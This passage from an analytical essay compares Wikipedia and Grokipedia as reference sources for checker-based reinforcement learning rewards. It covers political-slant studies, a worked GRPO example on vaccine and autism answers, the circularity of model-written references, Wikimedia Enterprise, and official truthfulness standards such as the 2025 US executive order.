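Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, found a different pattern among 1,614 American politicians. They used a program that estimates whether each sentence's writer supports conservatives or liberals. Nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of Democratic ones did. Among members of Congress, a biography's apparent slant varied about twice as much with the politician's voting record on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Biographies of Republicans whose races received money from Musk's political action committee showed no extra shift.

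One pair of sentences concerns Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, who signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Wikipedia's sentence reports the signing, while Grokipedia's begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The program estimated the chance that the writer supports conservatives at almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the program can't distinguish a writer who takes DeWine's side from one who accurately describes his position.

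A checker that splits answers into atomic claims would barely detect this difference, because both encyclopedias support the claim that DeWine signed the law in April 2019. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that at Grokipedia's launch, the two encyclopedias' articles on politics and conspiracy theories largely agreed on who did what to whom but differed in their evaluative language. Replacing the reference should therefore leave most rewards for names, dates and events unchanged, and affect contested subjects most.

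### The same answers with opposite rewards

Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, though the question is publicly disputed. Wikipedia's editors state the finding plainly. According to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Grokipedia's entry leaves the answer unclear and gives prominence to people with retracted papers.

Suppose a model answers the question eight times. Five answers state that research has found no link, and three state that the question is still open. The checker passes the answers that agree with the encyclopedia. GRPO then assigns the following advantages.

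| Answer | Number of answers | Advantage with Wikipedia | Advantage with Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research has found no link | 5 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| The question is still open | 3 | −1.29 | +1.29 |

Every sign reverses, although the model, question and checker are the same. Training makes the first answer more common with Wikipedia as the reference, and the second more common with Grokipedia. The average reward can rise steadily in both runs, so the developer could not tell from the training charts that anything was wrong.

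The example assumes that the checker reads Grokipedia's entry as DiResta does. A checker that fails only answers that the article contradicts might pass all eight, and the model would then learn nothing from them. What the model learns from this question therefore depends on how the checker treats an article that hedges.

### The argument over source rules

Critics of Wikipedia can accept that its editors follow their rules and still object to the result. Suppose five outlets sympathetic to the left and five sympathetic to the right cover a political dispute, and editors have rated one of the left's outlets and four of the right's as unreliable. That leaves four usable outlets on the left and one on the right, so an editor who represents the remaining coverage in proportion will give the left's view about four-fifths of the space. The neutrality policy can't correct this because it applies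 only after the source ratings have removed the other outlets.

There is some evidence that Wikipedia is slanted. Vlahos and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by David Rozado, which found that its articles tend to mention right-of-centre public figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones. They also cite research that links bias to the makeup of Wikipedia's editors, who are disproportionately Western, young, white and male. Critics think training on such a source would make the problem worse, because a model loses reward for a true statement that only disfavoured outlets have reported.

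Whether the uneven ratings make the reference biased depends on their cause. If the excluded outlets publish more falsehoods, excluding them makes the reference more accurate, and the uneven coverage is a side effect. If editors apply a stricter standard to outlets they dislike, the reference is biased. The outside scores that Triedman and Mantzarlis used partly support the first explanation, but a critic could reply that professional raters of news sites share the editors' outlook. A better test would be to trace a sample of claims from each outlet to primary documents, without telling the assessors which outlet made them.

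Defenders of Wikipedia mostly argue that anyone can see its bias and challenge it, not that it is free of bias. Each article has a public history of every edit and a page where editors argue about it. Koch and Posztos cite earlier research in which articles with more revisions were less biased, which suggests that these arguments reduce bias somewhat. Mohammadi and Yasseri contrast this openness with Grokipedia, where the model's decisions are hidden from readers.

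Most of this advantage disappears when a developer copies only the text of the articles. The copy may preserve one side's wording from the middle of a dispute, and the model can't correct it during training. A developer could also keep the edit histories and withhold rewards for sentences that editors had recently changed back and forth. That would exclude some of the least settled claims, but also some true ones that vandals often target.

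Other people would rather use several references than choose one. For the vaccine question, a checker that required both encyclopedias to support an answer might fail all eight answers, while one that accepted support from either might pass all eight, so the advantages would be zero in both cases. Zero advantages protect the model from one side's errors, but they also mean that a single poor reference can cancel the training signal on a question with strong evidence. Adding a third reference to break ties lets its curators decide the outcome whenever the first two disagree.

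Agreement between the two encyclopedias is also no extra evidence for a claim if Grok copied it from Wikipedia. Disagreement is easier to use, since it can flag claims for a person to examine or claims where training can reward the model for attributing each view.

### When a model wrote the reference

Grading a model against model-written text is circular, because errors can return to the model as ground truth. In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) found that Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's and added only the claim that her father had died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017.

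If a company uses this entry to train its next model, an answer that gives May 2021 earns the reward, whether or not the date is right. If the trained model then writes the next edition of the encyclopedia, it will probably repeat the date. The new model would agree perfectly with the new edition, although nobody had looked for a record of the death. Each further round would make the date seem better established without adding any evidence.

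A model can write a reference without this problem if something outside the model checks the result, such as a person with access to the original documents. Grok reviews its own suggestions, so that check isn't independent. Researchers who measure bias face the same difficulty. Vlahos and colleagues used political scientists' ratings of each party's ideology because ratings by language models would have depended partly on the biases under study.

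Errors can also spread through web search. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, which counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from AI systems. Most were in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, with fewer in Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. If a training reward relies on web search, the search could also return Grokipedia pages unless the developer blocks them. Errors on those pages could then affect the reward even if no one planted them to deceive.

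Wikipedia's editors have classed Grokipedia as a source to avoid, partly because of circular sourcing. They also restrict machine-written text in Wikipedia itself, and DiResta and Robertson write that Wikipedia "blocks AI submissions". Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that a language model wrote it and no person reviewed it, such as references to works that don't exist.

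Some machine-written text gets into Wikipedia. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran detection programs on new articles from August 2024 and flagged over 5% of the English ones. They had set the programs to flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5's release, so about a fifth of the flagged articles could be false alarms. The estimate covers only new articles, a small part of the encyclopedia, and predates the stricter rules. It also misses text that a person edited enough to escape detection.

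### Collections that people check

One way to keep machine-written text out of a reference is to use a copy from before such text was common. The programmer John Graham-Cumming maintains a catalogue of such collections called Low-background Steel. The name refers to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which some instruments need because later steel contains traces of fallout. A copy of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains very little text from language models. But it doesn't cover anything that has happened since, so it suits questions about Costa's buildings better than questions about SpaceX's shares.

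A collection that stays current needs people to check new entries, as in the open resource that Chaudhri and colleagues propose. It can include machine-written text, because a person compares each draft with outside evidence. But people may approve fluent drafts without reading the sources, and a record of approval doesn't show how carefully they checked.

Wikipedia is the largest collection of this kind in use, and AI may be reducing the number of people who visit and maintain it. Gildersleve (2025) warns that AI tools are taking its content and its audience. A reader who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't see the article and so can't correct it. Developers who rely on Wikipedia for ground truth therefore have an interest in helping it keep its volunteers.

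The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has begun to charge large companies for fast, reliable access to large volumes of Wikipedia articles, including new edits as they happen. The articles themselves remain free for anyone to reuse. On 15 January 2026, Wikipedia's 25th anniversary, the foundation announced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners of Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid service, alongside Google and several smaller companies.

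For training, a live feed would reduce the problem of old copies, because corrections could reach the checker within minutes. Vandalism could reach it just as quickly, but a short delay would help, since editors undo most obvious vandalism soon after it appears. The agreements neither give the companies a say in what articles state nor certify that any statement is true.

### Official standards of truth

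So far, developers have chosen the reference. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) asks whether society should set a standard instead. It proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. The standard applies to what a system states, so nobody has to find out what it believes, which would be much harder.

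By this standard, a chatbot that called SpaceX a private company in July 2026 would be negligent if it could have searched the news, but perhaps not if it had no access to recent information. Evans and colleagues suggest institutions to test systems before release and judge complaints afterwards. They also suggest training them on curated examples and with human feedback.

Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture institutions that evaluate whether AI statements are true. An evaluator that can penalize false statements can also penalize true ones that a government dislikes, and developers would then train their models to avoid making those statements. This would be censorship or propaganda in the name of accuracy. Because early standards could set a lasting precedent, Evans and colleagues want people to consider this danger before such institutions exist.

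A July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. To be neutral, models must not favour dogmas, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The rules apply only to government contracts, but a company that sells the same model to the government and the public may train it to suit the government.

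In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to collect documents from sellers, such as a summary of how the model works and the rules for its use. Agencies must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance doesn't supply an answer key or name an encyclopedia, so an agency that receives a complaint has to choose its own reference.

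That choice can matter even among official sources. Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stated on its web page about vaccines and autism that vaccines do not cause autism. It then revised the page to call that claim not "evidence-based". An agency that judged the eight vaccine answers against this page would have passed five of them before the revision and the other three after it, though the studies that found no link had not changed.
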